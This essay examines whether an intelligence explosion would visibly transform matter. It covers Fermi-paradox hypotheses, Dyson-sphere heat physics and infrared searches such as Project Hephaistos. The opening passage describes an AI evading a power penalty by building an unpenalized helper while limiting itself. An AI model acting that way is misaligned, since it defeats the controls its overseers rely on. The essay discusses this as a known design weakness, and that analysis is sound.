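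The proposed remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The rescued vase then counts as part of the normal world, and putting it back would be a new change. But once the machine has built a data centre, that is part of the normal world too, so the penalty discourages dismantling it. An intelligence explosion that dismantled its own equipment would need a rule that distinguishes the equipment, which should be removed, from its useful results, which should be kept. Neither comparison provides such a rule by itself.

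Another known weakness is that a machine penalized for increasing its own power may be able to build a helper that has no such penalty. It could then limit itself so that its measured power stays the same while the helper expands.

Designers could also avoid ambitious goals by giving each system one narrow task, fixed limits on computing and time, and no authority to start other systems. An intelligence explosion might then consist of millions of short research jobs, none of which would have much reason to take more matter. However, whoever assigned the jobs could keep asking for more, so the total resources used would depend on the goals of the people or programs in charge. One of the jobs might also be to design a better AI, which wouldn't automatically have the same limits.

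A system that finishes its job and stops leaves its data centre standing, so it would need explicit instructions to clean up. Dismantling has to be a separate job, with its own budget and someone to check that it was done.

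## Are there reasons to expect advanced intelligence to stay small or quiet?

Several writers think advanced intelligence would stay small or quiet even if engineers didn't build restraint into it. Their reasons include the slowness of messages between stars and the falling temperature of the universe. Most of them wrote to explain the Fermi paradox, so they discuss whole civilizations, usually run by machines, rather than single AI systems.

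### City-states and empires

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, compares two simplified models. An "empire-state" keeps adding territory among the stars. A "city-state" stays in its home planetary system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently. He expects real civilizations to mix the two, but thinks the city-state is much closer to the usual outcome.

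Ćirković's main argument is that machines would lack the biological motives for expansion. Living things spread because natural selection favours those that leave more descendants and fill new territory before their competitors do. Like many writers on the subject, he expects machines to succeed biological intelligence. Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* offers the same idea as a possible answer to where the aliens are. In Ćirković's view, software minds would have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect. He criticises futurists for explaining human conquest by evolution and then expecting machines to go on conquering without those biological motives.

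Losing those motives would remove only one cause of expansion. A machine without biological urges would still have a reason to acquire matter whenever matter served its goal (instrumental convergence). Selection can also act without genes. If some programs copy themselves onto new hardware more readily than others, they will soon occupy most of it. Ćirković suggests that other kinds of evolution could replace natural selection, but he doesn't show that self-copying programs would escape it.

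His argument about communication is stronger because it depends on physics. The larger a civilization grows, the longer its messages take, and he argues that beyond some size these delays reduce efficiency more than the extra resources increase it. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, the 0.04 seconds a signal takes to travel the width of the Earth would feel like half a day. Sending a question to the nearest star and getting an answer takes 8.5 years, which would feel like 8.5 million.

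This is a good reason for a single mind to stay compact, but a civilization can do a lot of work without its parts communicating. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilization the size of a supercluster, a group of many galaxies. That delay would cripple a civilization whose parts all had to agree before each step, but it would hardly matter to one that wanted as many happy minds as possible, each living locally.

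Ćirković also doubts that a civilization would have to leave when its star died. He says the gravitational field of the star's remnant holds at least ten times as much usable energy as fusion provides. A city-state would not be cut off either, since it could watch the Galaxy through tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad.

However, the city-state is small only compared with a galaxy. By his definition, an advanced civilization uses all the energy resources of its planetary system, which to anyone living there would be an explosion that transforms matter. He argues that it would still be almost invisible because an efficient civilization wastes no light, just as a good street lamp doesn't light up the sky. The comparison is misleading because even an efficient civilization that ran on all its star's light would have to give off nearly all of that energy as waste heat.

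### Inward to a black hole

The futurist John Smart goes further in his transcension hypothesis, published in 2012. He points out that each generation of computers does more with less space, time, energy and matter, and expects this trend to end in something like a black hole, the densest object possible. He compares this to the growth of an embryo. In his view, the details vary, but the same developmental process leads almost every advanced civilization inward, and the few that don't follow it are failures of development. Time also passes more slowly near a black hole, so a civilization there could reach the far future sooner by its own clocks. Smart suggests that civilizations could even meet when their black holes merged.

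Making a computer denser helps less than the trend suggests. By Lloyd's formula, the maximum number of operations a computer can do each second depends on its energy, so squeezing the same kilogram into a smaller space doesn't raise that maximum. It does shorten the delays between parts, which helps when each step of a calculation depends on the last. Time also passes more slowly near a black hole, which is a handicap if there are rivals. A machine hovering at 1.01 times the horizon's radius would experience one year while machines far away experienced ten.

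Something small can also use a lot of matter if it is dense. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would be less than 2 centimetres across, but making it would take as much matter as the Earth contains.

Ivliev replies that a civilization could turn inward and still send backups far away. A single accident or internal war could destroy a civilization concentrated in one place, so it has a reason to devote a tiny fraction of its resources to them. For Smart's hypothesis to hold, even that small use of resources would have to be unattractive.

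### Waiting for a colder universe

In the aestivation hypothesis, Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilizations might go dormant, as aestivating animals do during a hot summer. A civilization would first expand over a large region, because the accelerating expansion of space is carrying distant matter out of reach. It would then shut nearly everything down and do its main computing trillions of years later. Ćirković, one of the three people who proposed the hypothesis, had argued nine years earlier against the kind of expansion that a civilization would begin with.

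The reason for waiting is the Landauer limit, which falls with temperature. With an amount of energy E, a computer that sheds its heat at temperature T can erase at most

$$n = \frac{E}{kT\ln 2}$$

bits, so halving the temperature doubles the number. The coldest widespread place to put heat is the background radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 2.7 kelvin. It cools as space expands, but theory predicts that the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off an extremely faint radiation of its own, at about 2.67 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin. The background will have cooled to that level in about 1.4 trillion years. There is no gain in waiting longer, and the total gain is

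$$\frac{2.7}{2.67\times10^{-30}}\approx10^{30}.$$

Converting the Earth's whole mass into energy at that time could power more computing than converting the whole observable universe today.

The full gain would be almost unusable. A computer heats itself as it runs, so it could stay that cold only by running extremely slowly. Even for a civilization the size of a supercluster, the heat from erasing one bit would take about 10<sup>17</sup> years to escape. Less extreme cases in the same paper give much smaller gains.

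| What sets the working temperature | Temperature | Gain compared with 2.7 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Faint radiation from the cosmic horizon | 2.67 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| The point at which quantum effects, rather than heat, cause most memory errors | 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin | 270 million |
| The civilization's own heat, if it must use up a supercluster's ordinary matter within 10<sup>33</sup> years | 7.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> kelvin | 360,000 |

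The deadline in the last row allows for proton decay, which physicists have never observed. A gain of 360,000 might still be worth staying dormant for a very long time. A civilization that could convert matter directly into energy wouldn't need to extinguish the stars first, because a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime.

In 2019, Charles Bennett, whose work on reversible computing appears above, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel objected that the calculation assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by radiating heat into space. Today's universe contains vast amounts of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and this matter can absorb the computer's disorder instead. Erasing one bit in the computer uses up one bit of order in the matter, whether it happens now or in a trillion years.

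A box of gas shows why the number of bits that can be erased doesn't depend on temperature. Suppose N molecules at temperature T occupy the left half of the box. If they expand slowly into the whole box at that temperature, they can do NkT ln 2 of work. Erasing a bit takes kT ln 2, so the gas can supply enough work to erase N bits. At a thousandth of the temperature, each erasure takes a thousandth as much work, but the gas also does only a thousandth as much, so it can still erase N bits. The same is true of the supply of aligned atomic spins that Sandberg and colleagues mentioned as an alternative to energy.

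Fuel may be different, because a kilogram of hydrogen can release the same energy at any date. A civilization that could only shed its heat by radiating it to the sky might therefore gain by saving its hydrogen. But it could save the hydrogen and stay active, using resources that don't become more useful with time. The objection seriously weakens the idea that civilizations would be inactive now, even if some of the gain from waiting remains.

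### Popov and Ivliev on what a rational AI would build

In May 2026, in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov offered a different reason for civilizations to stay at home. As Ivliev summarises it, civilizations become too complex for their members to steer, so they hand more of their major decisions to AI. If the desire to fill the Galaxy comes mainly from prestige and romance, filling it would not appeal to rational machines.

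Ivliev accepts that a rational AI might reject empires and grand voyages by human crews, but thinks it would approve of small automated probes carrying scientific and genetic records as backups. He points out that what is rational depends on the goal, so Popov's argument depends on the AI's goals. If its owners wanted glory and it shared their goal, it would pursue glory efficiently.

Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe, which has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy at 1% of the speed of light, would take about 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years. There are roughly 10,000 planetary systems within that distance, so one launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of them. This would take an average of 1.4 megawatts, less than a ten-millionth of the power the world uses now, excluding whatever energy the probes need to slow down when they arrive.

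He estimates that if each successful probe then built two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. Even a billion sites of 1,000 tonnes each would together weigh only as much as an asteroid about 9 kilometres across.

He sums up the case for backups as

$$pV > c,$$

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization living in one place, V is the value it puts on its survival, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, he concludes that even a small p is enough.

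The formula leaves out two probabilities. A backup is worth pV only if it is certain to work, and it might turn against the civilization that sent it. If w is the chance that it works and d is the chance that it or its descendants destroy their makers, the condition becomes

$$(pw-d)V>c.$$

If p is 10% and w is 1%, the backups are a bad idea when d is more than 0.1%, however few resources the probes require. A cautious AI could therefore agree with Popov for a reason unrelated to prestige.

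Ivliev would reduce this danger by limiting how often probes copy themselves, auditing each site and keeping the power to shut it down. An order sent at the speed of light would overtake a probe travelling at 1% of that speed. But the order would take 30,000 years to cross 30,000 light-years, and it would fail if the site no longer accepted commands. The delays in Ćirković's argument don't prevent expansion here, but they make expansion harder to control, which gives a civilization that wants control a reason to stay compact.

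### Diminishing returns

A civilization might also stay small because extra resources stopped helping it much. Some problems get harder so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power makes little difference. For example, each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of possible keys. Suppose a computer erases one bit per guess, using the minimum energy that physics requires for this at room temperature (the Landauer limit). With all the Sun's output for a thousand years, it could try every key of about 191 digits. Taking over the whole Galaxy, treated as 100 billion such stars, would raise that to about 228 digits.

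Other goals have no such diminishing returns. A civilization that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible could create about 100 billion times as many with 100 billion stars as with one. The argument also holds only if the returns from expanding are worth less than the resources it takes, and it takes very few if Ivliev is roughly right about what probes require. The argument works best for goals a civilization can fully achieve with what it has at home.

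Sandberg and colleagues think "stay at home" civilizations of this kind might be common. If waiting does multiply the value of energy, a civilization with limited goals could eventually meet them without leaving its neighbourhood. They add that waiting is risky because a more expansive civilization might arrive in the meantime.

### One exception could fill a galaxy

Even if most civilizations stayed small, one that didn't could fill the Galaxy. If N civilizations each have an independent chance q of expanding, the chance that none of them does is

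$$(1-q)^N.$$

If ten civilizations each had an independent 5% chance of expanding, the chance that none did would be about 60%. With a thousand civilizations and a 1% chance each, it would be about 1 in 23,000. Each of the thousand would need a less than 0.07% chance of expanding for there to be an even chance that none did.

It is less likely that every civilization stays quiet if groups inside each one can launch probes on their own. A thousand civilizations with a thousand independent groups each would give a million chances for expansion to begin. An intelligence explosion might remove this problem by putting one system firmly in charge of each civilization, but that system would also need a goal that favoured staying small.

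Ivliev raises this objection against Popov, whose argument is vulnerable to it because different machines may have different goals. The argument from diminishing returns has the same weakness, since it needs every civilization to have the right sort of goal. Ćirković expects advanced civilizations to recognise that a race to use up cosmic resources would be wasteful and to commit early to a different path. But starting a race can still benefit a civilization even if the race leaves everyone worse off. Ćirković also notes that city-states have greatly outnumbered empires in human history, though he calls this his weakest evidence. It arguably supports the other side, since Macedon and later Rome took control of the Greek city-states he admires.

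Smart tries to answer the objection by treating the inward path as a law of development with very few exceptions, but a few could be enough. The human body has about 30 trillion cells with elaborate controls on their growth, yet a single cell that escapes those controls can become a tumour.

To explain why anyone would expand, Ivliev needs only some civilizations to want backups. His claim that expansion would be quiet is harder to defend, because a single civilization that preferred planet-sized computers would make it loud. His argument also relies on probes needing few resources, which would help such a civilization spread too.

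The objection assumes that civilizations choose independently. It is much weaker if only a few civilizations have existed, or if something prevents all of them from expanding. A physical barrier would do this, and an early civilization that controlled all later ones might too.

### Could a first mover enforce restraint?

Sandberg and colleagues admit that no explanation should depend on every civilization independently making the same choice. They suggest that a civilization planning to sleep for a trillion years would have reason to leave machines to protect its resources. The machines might, for example, prevent anyone from launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization. If we lived in a region guarded by such machines, all the civilizations we could see might appear to have chosen restraint. Ćirković mentions a similar idea, in which efficient city-states contain any neighbour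 that tries to build an empire.

The guards would have to be close to what they guarded. Suppose the nearest one is 50 light-years from a new civilization. News of a forbidden factory would take 50 years to reach it, and machines travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take another 5,000 years to arrive. A million-kilogram factory that doubled in mass every year would reach the mass of Mercury in 58 years. A reliable ban would therefore need a guard in almost every planetary system, so the enforcer would have to spread across the Galaxy first.

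The guards need not take much matter. A hundred billion of them at 10 kilograms each would together weigh a billion tonnes, as much as an asteroid less than a kilometre across. Making them effective and keeping them loyal would be harder. A 10-kilogram machine would have to notice the factory early and build weapons from local material. Sandberg and colleagues think that redundant copies could keep such a system working for an extremely long time. However, if each guard had even a one-in-a-billion chance of starting to copy itself without limit, about a hundred would do so.

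The enforcer would also need a large head start, because its guards would take about ten million years to cross the Galaxy at 1% of the speed of light. If ten civilizations capable of expansion arose at random times over ten billion years, the first would almost always finish spreading its guards before the second appeared. With a thousand civilizations, it would do so only about 37% of the time.

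Two large civilizations that met while expanding would probably be evenly matched, according to Sandberg and colleagues. They could fight, settle on a border or join together, but neither could simply impose its rules on the other. One could discourage an invasion by threatening to destroy its own resources before the invader could take them. This threat would deter an invader that wanted the resources for itself, but not one that mainly wanted to stop its rival from using them.

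Enforcement is therefore most plausible when there are few civilizations and the first has a long lead. The single-exception objection is also weakest when there are few. With many civilizations, an enforcer is needed more, but it is less likely that any of them got far enough ahead to act as one.

### Small, faint or delayed

These proposals all offer reasons why we might fail to notice an advanced civilization, but they imply very different footprints.

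| Proposal | Matter it involves | Why it might escape notice | Does it need every civilization to behave alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-state | Up to one planetary system | It stays near home and uses energy efficiently | Yes, unless neighbours contain any expanders |
| Transcension | Unspecified, possibly a planet or more | It becomes extremely dense | Yes |
| Aestivation | As much as it can reach | It saves most of its activity for later | No, if its guards can restrain others |
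| Popov's rational AI | Little beyond its home region | It sees no point in large-scale expansion | Yes |
| Ivliev's quiet expansion | A little in each of many systems | It spreads its equipment very thinly | Not to expand, but all expanders must stay quiet |
| Diminishing returns | Enough to meet a limited goal | It stops when more would hardly help | Yes |

Only the argument from diminishing returns gives a direct reason to use little matter in total, and it applies only to some goals. Popov's argument rules out a galactic empire but would allow heavy industry at home. An aestivating civilization has a small footprint now because it plans an enormous one later. Under the other three arguments, a civilization could use anything from the mass of an asteroid to that of a planetary system, and it stays out of sight because of where it puts that mass.

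None of the six gives a reason to dismantle the machinery. For example, a sleeping civilization still needs its guards, and a backup has to be kept to be useful.

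## What could telescopes see of each scenario, and what have they found?

Telescopes could easily miss small guards and backups. The waste heat of a Dyson sphere should be much easier to find, and astronomers have searched for it with infrared telescopes.

### How warm would a Dyson sphere be?

A Dyson sphere can't store the energy it collects for long. If machinery with the mass of the Earth kept all the Sun's output, it would gain about 5.5 megajoules per kilogram every day, enough to melt rock. To last, the sphere must give off energy as fast as it absorbs it. Some of that energy could leave as a radio beam, as Wright points out, but whatever the sphere uses for computing or for keeping things alive ends up as heat.

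A black surface at temperature T radiates σT<sup>4</sup> watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. If a full shell of radius R surrounds a star of total power L and radiates only outward, then

$$L=4\pi R^2\sigma T^4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\left(\frac{L}{4\pi R^2\sigma}\right)^{1/4}.$$

For the Sun, L is 3.83 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. A shell at the Earth's distance, 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, would be about 394 kelvin, or 121°C, and shine most brightly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres. Ten times farther out, the same power spreads over 100 times the area, so the temperature falls to about 124 kelvin and the peak moves to about 23 micrometres. The nearer shell is hotter than the Earth because a planet radiates from its whole surface, which is four times the area that catches sunlight. Separate collectors in a thin swarm can also radiate in several directions,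 so they would be somewhat cooler than 394 kelvin.

The heat is usually much easier to notice than the missing starlight. Suppose collectors at 394 kelvin capture 10% of a Sun-like star's light. In visible light the star looks 10% dimmer, which astronomers could attribute to dust or a slight error in its measured distance. At 10 micrometres, where the star emits very little, the collectors make the system about 35 times as bright as the bare star. Humanity is far from producing such a signal. By Wright's estimate, people have put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, which block less than a millionth of a trillionth of the Sun's light.

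### Hot and small, or cold and enormous?

Where builders would put their collectors depends on how much matter they have, and Wright expects those with little to build as close to the star as their machines can tolerate. A computer at the Landauer limit does less with each joule when it runs hotter, but a panel catches 100 times as much light at a tenth of the distance. By Wright's formulas, moving a panel from the Earth's distance to a tenth of that would cut the computing it gets from each joule by almost three-quarters but increase its total computing about 27-fold. The panel would glow at about 1,245 kelvin, and its parts would have to work at that temperature.

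Once the builders have enough matter to surround the star, they can use more to make the sphere larger and colder, but its computing rate rises only with the fourth root of its mass. Doubling the mass raises the rate by about 20%, and they would need 16 times the mass to double it.

Nested shells don't help much either. In Robert Bradbury's proposed "Matrioshka brain", each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that at the Landauer limit, two shells together do the same amount of computing as the outer one could do alone. The total depends only on how much the entropy of the light increases between the star's surface and the outermost radiators, so the inner shell only does some of the computing that the outer one could have done.

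The result is different for computers far less efficient than the limit, if their speed depends on the energy they use, not their temperature. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could then do about 3.6 joules of work for each joule of starlight, because the energy becomes heat after each use and the next shell can reuse part of it. But the coldest shell would need 100 million times the area of the hottest.

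Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, expects a civilization that uses a whole galaxy's light to do so at very low temperatures. A sphere of habitats around the Sun, with walls weighing a tonne per square metre, would need about 60 times the Earth's mass in material. Much of a galaxy's light comes from red giants hundreds of times as bright as the Sun, and a habitable sphere around one could weigh as much as the star. Builders who want only energy can use much thinner material and have no reason to keep it at a comfortable temperature.

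Lacki suggests a civilization could fill its galaxy with artificial dust grains that act as tiny antennas. With enough grains, the galaxy becomes opaque and gives off its heat from its outer surface, at no more than about one degree above the 2.7-kelvin background radiation. He calls such a galaxy a blackbox.

Wright and Lacki differ mainly because Wright assumes that matter is hard to gather, while Lacki thinks that very thin material could cover a galaxy. Cooling from 300 kelvin to 3.7 would raise a heat engine's maximum efficiency only from about 95% to nearly 100%, but it would reduce the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, about 80-fold. The case for a blackbox is therefore much stronger if the builders want to compute. Because astronomers don't know the builders' aims or constraints, they must search a wide range of wavelengths.

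| Structure | Temperature | Brightest wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| Full shell at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun | 1,245 kelvin | 2.3 micrometres |
| Full shell at the Earth's distance | 394 kelvin | 7.4 micrometres |
| Full shell at ten times the Earth's distance | 124 kelvin | 23 micrometres |
| Galaxy wrapped in cold artificial dust | 3 to 4 kelvin | A little under 1 millimetre |

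### Searches among the stars

The Earth's atmosphere glows and absorbs light in the mid-infrared, so thorough searches need telescopes in space. Only three missions, IRAS, AKARI and WISE, have mapped the whole sky at these wavelengths. Richard Carrigan searched the IRAS data and reported four good candidates in 2009. According to a review by Wright (2020), all four were probably distant red giants. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed looking for such heat in 1960, had expected false alarms and advised against calling any object artificial unless it looked abnormal in at least two independent kinds of observation.

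The largest recent effort is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden. It combines WISE data with distances from Gaia, a European satellite that measured the positions of more than a billion stars. In the project's first paper, Suazo and colleagues (2022) set upper limits on how common partial Dyson spheres could be within about 16,000 light-years. In its fourth, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) call these limits relatively weak except for nearly complete spheres, because several natural processes also make stars bright in the infrared. Young stars surrounded by dust are among the worst sources of false candidates.

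For the second paper, Suazo and colleagues (2024) examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They compared each star's brightness, from visible light to 22 micrometres, with models of a star partly surrounded by a Dyson sphere. They rejected stars that showed signs of youth or whose light had another natural explanation. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. In the third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) report that the spheres that best fit these candidates would have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and cover 7% to 17% of the star.

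One natural explanation was warm dust from colliding planets or asteroids. Astronomers know of similarly bright dust discs around stars more like the Sun, but the only M dwarfs they had found with such discs also gave off hydrogen light, a possible sign of youth. Korn and colleagues took spectra of two of the seven candidates and three similar stars. Four of the five showed no hydrogen light, and the fifth showed only a weak glow that ordinary magnetic activity could explain. All five looked like normal adult M dwarfs, which made the infrared light harder to explain.

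The infrared light could instead have come from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs a point of light to a width of about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it can easily merge a star with a galaxy behind it. Ren, Garrett and Siemion, in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), found radio sources close to three of the seven stars. M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves that current surveys can detect, but galaxies with active black holes often do.

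The same team followed up one of the three, candidate G, in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025). The radio waves came from an active black hole in a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The galaxy appeared to be a hot dust-obscured galaxy, a rare type in which dust absorbs the black hole's visible light and re-emits it as infrared. In the WISE images, the shorter wavelengths came from the star and the longer ones mostly from the galaxy, so their combined light looked like that of a star with a cool Dyson sphere.

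Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the others by measuring whether the infrared light was centred on the star. They estimated the uncertainty in its position as

$$\sigma_{\text{position}}\approx\frac{\text{width of the blur}}{2.355\times\text{signal-to-noise ratio}}.$$

A 6.5-arcsecond blur can reveal a shift of much less than one arcsecond if the signal is ten times the noise. They corrected for each star's movement between the Gaia and WISE observations and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images. They found significant contamination of two candidates, but nothing obvious near candidate D and only marginal signs near E.

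The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) then settled both cases. It observed D and E in July and September 2025, and Zackrisson and colleagues found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2% of the light in D and 10% in E. A Dyson sphere at the fitted temperature would appear less than 0.01 arcseconds wide at the distance of these stars, far too small for JWST to separate from its star. The background light also contained spectral lines stretched by the expansion of the universe, which placed the sources far outside our galaxy.

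| Candidate | Best-fitting sphere | What astronomers have found since |
|---|---|---|
| A | 138 kelvin, 8% coverage | A nearby radio source that suggests a background galaxy |
| B | 275 kelvin, 7% | Significant contamination, with a radio source at almost the same position |
| C | 187 kelvin, 14% | Significant contamination, with another infrared source 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 kelvin, 16% | A background galaxy, confirmed with JWST |
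| E | 180 kelvin, 8% | A background galaxy, confirmed with JWST |
| F | 176 kelvin, 17% | Marginal signs of contamination |
| G | 100 kelvin, 13% | A background galaxy with an active black hole |

Ren and colleagues also checked three later candidates, H, I and J. H and J show marginal signs of contamination, and candidate I shows no obvious sign. But the signal from candidate I at 12 micrometres is only 2.4 times the noise, too weak to have passed the original search's tests. The same check had not revealed the galaxy behind D, so it could have missed one behind candidate I as well.

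Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about 1.2 stars in every 100,000 have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, which gives about two cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because the galaxy behind them added light. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. That number is too high, since the search would have rejected many of the galaxies for other reasons, but a large search can still easily produce a few convincing false candidates by chance.

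It is still uncertain whether galaxies like these explain every candidate. Seven chance alignments would require at least 0.5 suitable galaxies per square degree of sky, and published counts of hot dust-obscured galaxies give only about 0.03. But those counts cover mostly brighter galaxies, and fainter ones are probably far more common. At least five of the original seven candidates already show a background source or strong signs of one, so a background source is also a more likely explanation for the other two than a Dyson sphere.

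Further JWST observations could settle them. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) predicts that a Dyson sphere would have a smooth spectrum without the features of natural silicate dust, and estimates that JWST could detect complete spheres around red and white dwarfs within about 330 light-years. Surveying the whole sky this way would be impractical because JWST observes only a tiny patch at a time. Around the very nearest stars, a sphere the size of Earth's orbit would appear large enough to photograph directly.

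### Searches among the galaxies

A civilization that had surrounded most of the stars in its galaxy would be visible from much farther away. Griffith and colleagues (2015) searched WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies for unusually strong mid-infrared light. Lacki reports that they ruled out any galaxy in the sample turning 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and set weaker limits on galaxies turning a half or a quarter of it into heat. Wright calculates that a swarm thick enough to make good use of its material might let about 14% of the light through and absorb the other 86%, which would put a galaxy full of such swarms just above the 85% threshold.

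Partial conversion is harder to rule out because galaxies contain natural dust, which typically absorbs about half of their ultraviolet and visible light. Most of this dust is about 20 kelvin and glows at wavelengths longer than those WISE observed, but dust near large groups of young stars can reach 100 kelvin or more. A galaxy with Dyson spheres around 10% of its stars might therefore look like one that was forming stars quickly.

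Lacki searched for blackboxes using data from Planck, a European satellite that mapped the background radiation. A blackbox would appear as a patch slightly warmer than this background. He examined Planck's catalogue of sources detected at a wavelength of 3 millimetres and found none with the right spectrum. This ruled out any completely shrouded galaxy similar to the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light-years, a volume that contains about three million galaxies. He estimated that a more detailed search of the same catalogue could cover 30 million galaxies.

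| Search | Sample | What it would have found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suazo and colleagues (2024) | About 5 million stars | Cool, partial Dyson spheres | Seven candidates, none confirmed |
| Griffith and colleagues (2015) | About 100,000 galaxies | Galaxies that turn at least 85% of their starlight into mid-infrared heat | None |
| Lacki | About 3 million galaxies | Galaxies completely wrapped in dust at 3 to 4 kelvin | None |

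Lacki's search found no blackboxes among three million galaxies. If it would have caught every one in its range, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about one in a million galaxies are blackboxes. The same reasoning applied to Griffith and colleagues' sample gives an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 for galaxies with nearly all their stars enclosed. We can learn little from either search about galaxies whose builders keep their machinery at around 20 kelvin, because natural dust would be the obvious explanation for the heat they give off.

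### Could anyone see a lean explosion?

Suppose the billion minds described earlier did their thousand years' worth of thinking in one year, on a planet like Earth. At the Landauer limit, with one bit erased per operation, this would take about 3 megawatts. That would add only one part in 40 billion to the roughly 10<sup>17</sup> watts of heat that Earth gives off.

| How the minds run | Power during the year | Share of the Earth's heat |
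|---|---|---|
| At the Landauer limit, 1 bit erased per operation | 3 megawatts | 1 part in 40 billion |
| At the limit, 1,000 bits per operation | 3 gigawatts | 1 part in 40 million |
| As efficiently as human brains | 20 terawatts | 1 part in 6,000 |
| On chips like Nvidia's H100 | 1,000 terawatts | 1 part in 120 |

The last row is a lot of heat by human standards, but even that much would be hard to notice from another star. The sunlight that reaches the Earth varies by about 7% over the year because the Earth's orbit isn't a perfect circle, and clouds change how much of it the planet absorbs. An astronomer would first have to separate the planet from its far brighter star, and then distinguish an extra 1% of heat from those changes.

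No foreseeable telescope could detect the 3-megawatt case. From the distance of the nearest star, a mirror the size of JWST's would collect only about ten photons from the computers during the whole year, but more than 10,000 every second from the planet around them.

Moving the computers into space would remove the planet's glare but wouldn't make them easy to find, even in our own Solar System. A one-kilometre asteroid in the middle of the asteroid belt absorbs about 140 megawatts of sunlight. Three megawatts of computing inside it would make it about 2% brighter in the infrared, a difference that ordinary variation in size or surface could explain.

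### Fainter signs

A lean explosion would give off so little heat that a search would have to look for other evidence, such as artefacts in the Solar System. The physicist Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960 that other civilizations might send messenger probes, and Robert Freitas later developed the search for such objects into a programme of its own. In 2023, Wright still described this field as relatively undeveloped compared with listening for radio signals.

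Ivliev is premature in treating the absence of known artefacts as evidence that no old, expanding civilization has existed within reach of us, because so much of the Solar System has not been searched in enough detail to find them. Even on the Moon, the sharpest pictures from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter show about half a metre per pixel, so a 10-kilogram probe would probably be smaller than one pixel, and a buried one would not appear at all.

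Odd isotope ratios would be easier to recognise, but measuring them requires a sample. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 almost everywhere in the Solar System, so a fragment with only 0.3% would deserve a close look. Geologists already measure isotopes to date meteorites and Moon rocks, so they might notice such a fragment by accident. But the Apollo astronauts brought back only 382 kilograms of material, from six sites.

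Telescopes could detect asteroid mining around another star only if it were enormous. If builders ground up 15 million tonnes of rock, as much as the billion AI chips and their servers would weigh, into grains with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, and spread them around a star as far out as the Earth is from the Sun, the grains would intercept about one part in 75 billion of the star's light. The Hephaistos candidates stood out because something seemed to intercept 7% to 17% of their light. Even if mining produced that much dust, astronomers would still have to rule out a collision between planets as the source.

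A large explosion that ended quickly might instead appear as a brief infrared flare. To find one, astronomers need to observe the same stars repeatedly, and they have few repeated observations in the mid-infrared. IRAS surveyed the sky in 1983 and WISE in 2010, so comparing their data could reveal a source that appeared or vanished in between. But IRAS was much less sensitive and could not have detected any of the Hephaistos candidates, so the comparison works only for much brighter sources.

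WISE ran out of coolant in 2010, but it continued observing at 3.4 and 4.6 micrometres, with a break, until 2024. At 4.6 micrometres, a full shell at 394 kelvin would be about 12 times as bright as the bare Sun. If builders finished or removed such a shell during those years, the data could include the change. A shell at 124 kelvin would emit almost no light at that wavelength, so WISE would have detected the star's disappearance but not the shell's heat.

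## What does a silent sky tell us about intelligence explosions?

Astronomers have confirmed no Dyson spheres or engineered galaxies, but their searches could hardly have detected an intelligence explosion that used little matter and energy. A silent sky is therefore good evidence against some kinds of intelligence explosion and almost no evidence against others. The strength of the evidence depends on how fast the machines would spread and on how we account for our own existence as observers.

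### Three hypotheses

Intelligence explosions might be rare, because life, intelligence or advanced AI seldom arises. They might be common and lean, or common and matter-transforming. Bayes' rule compares such hypotheses by multiplying the probability each had beforehand by the chance of a silent sky if it is true, and then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(H\mid\text{silence})=\frac{P(H)\,P(\text{silence}\mid H)}{\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(\text{silence}\mid H_i)}.$$

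| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 33.3% | 1 | 49.3% |
| Common and lean | 33.3% | 0.98 | 48.3% |
| Common and matter-transforming | 33.3% | 0.05 | 2.5% |

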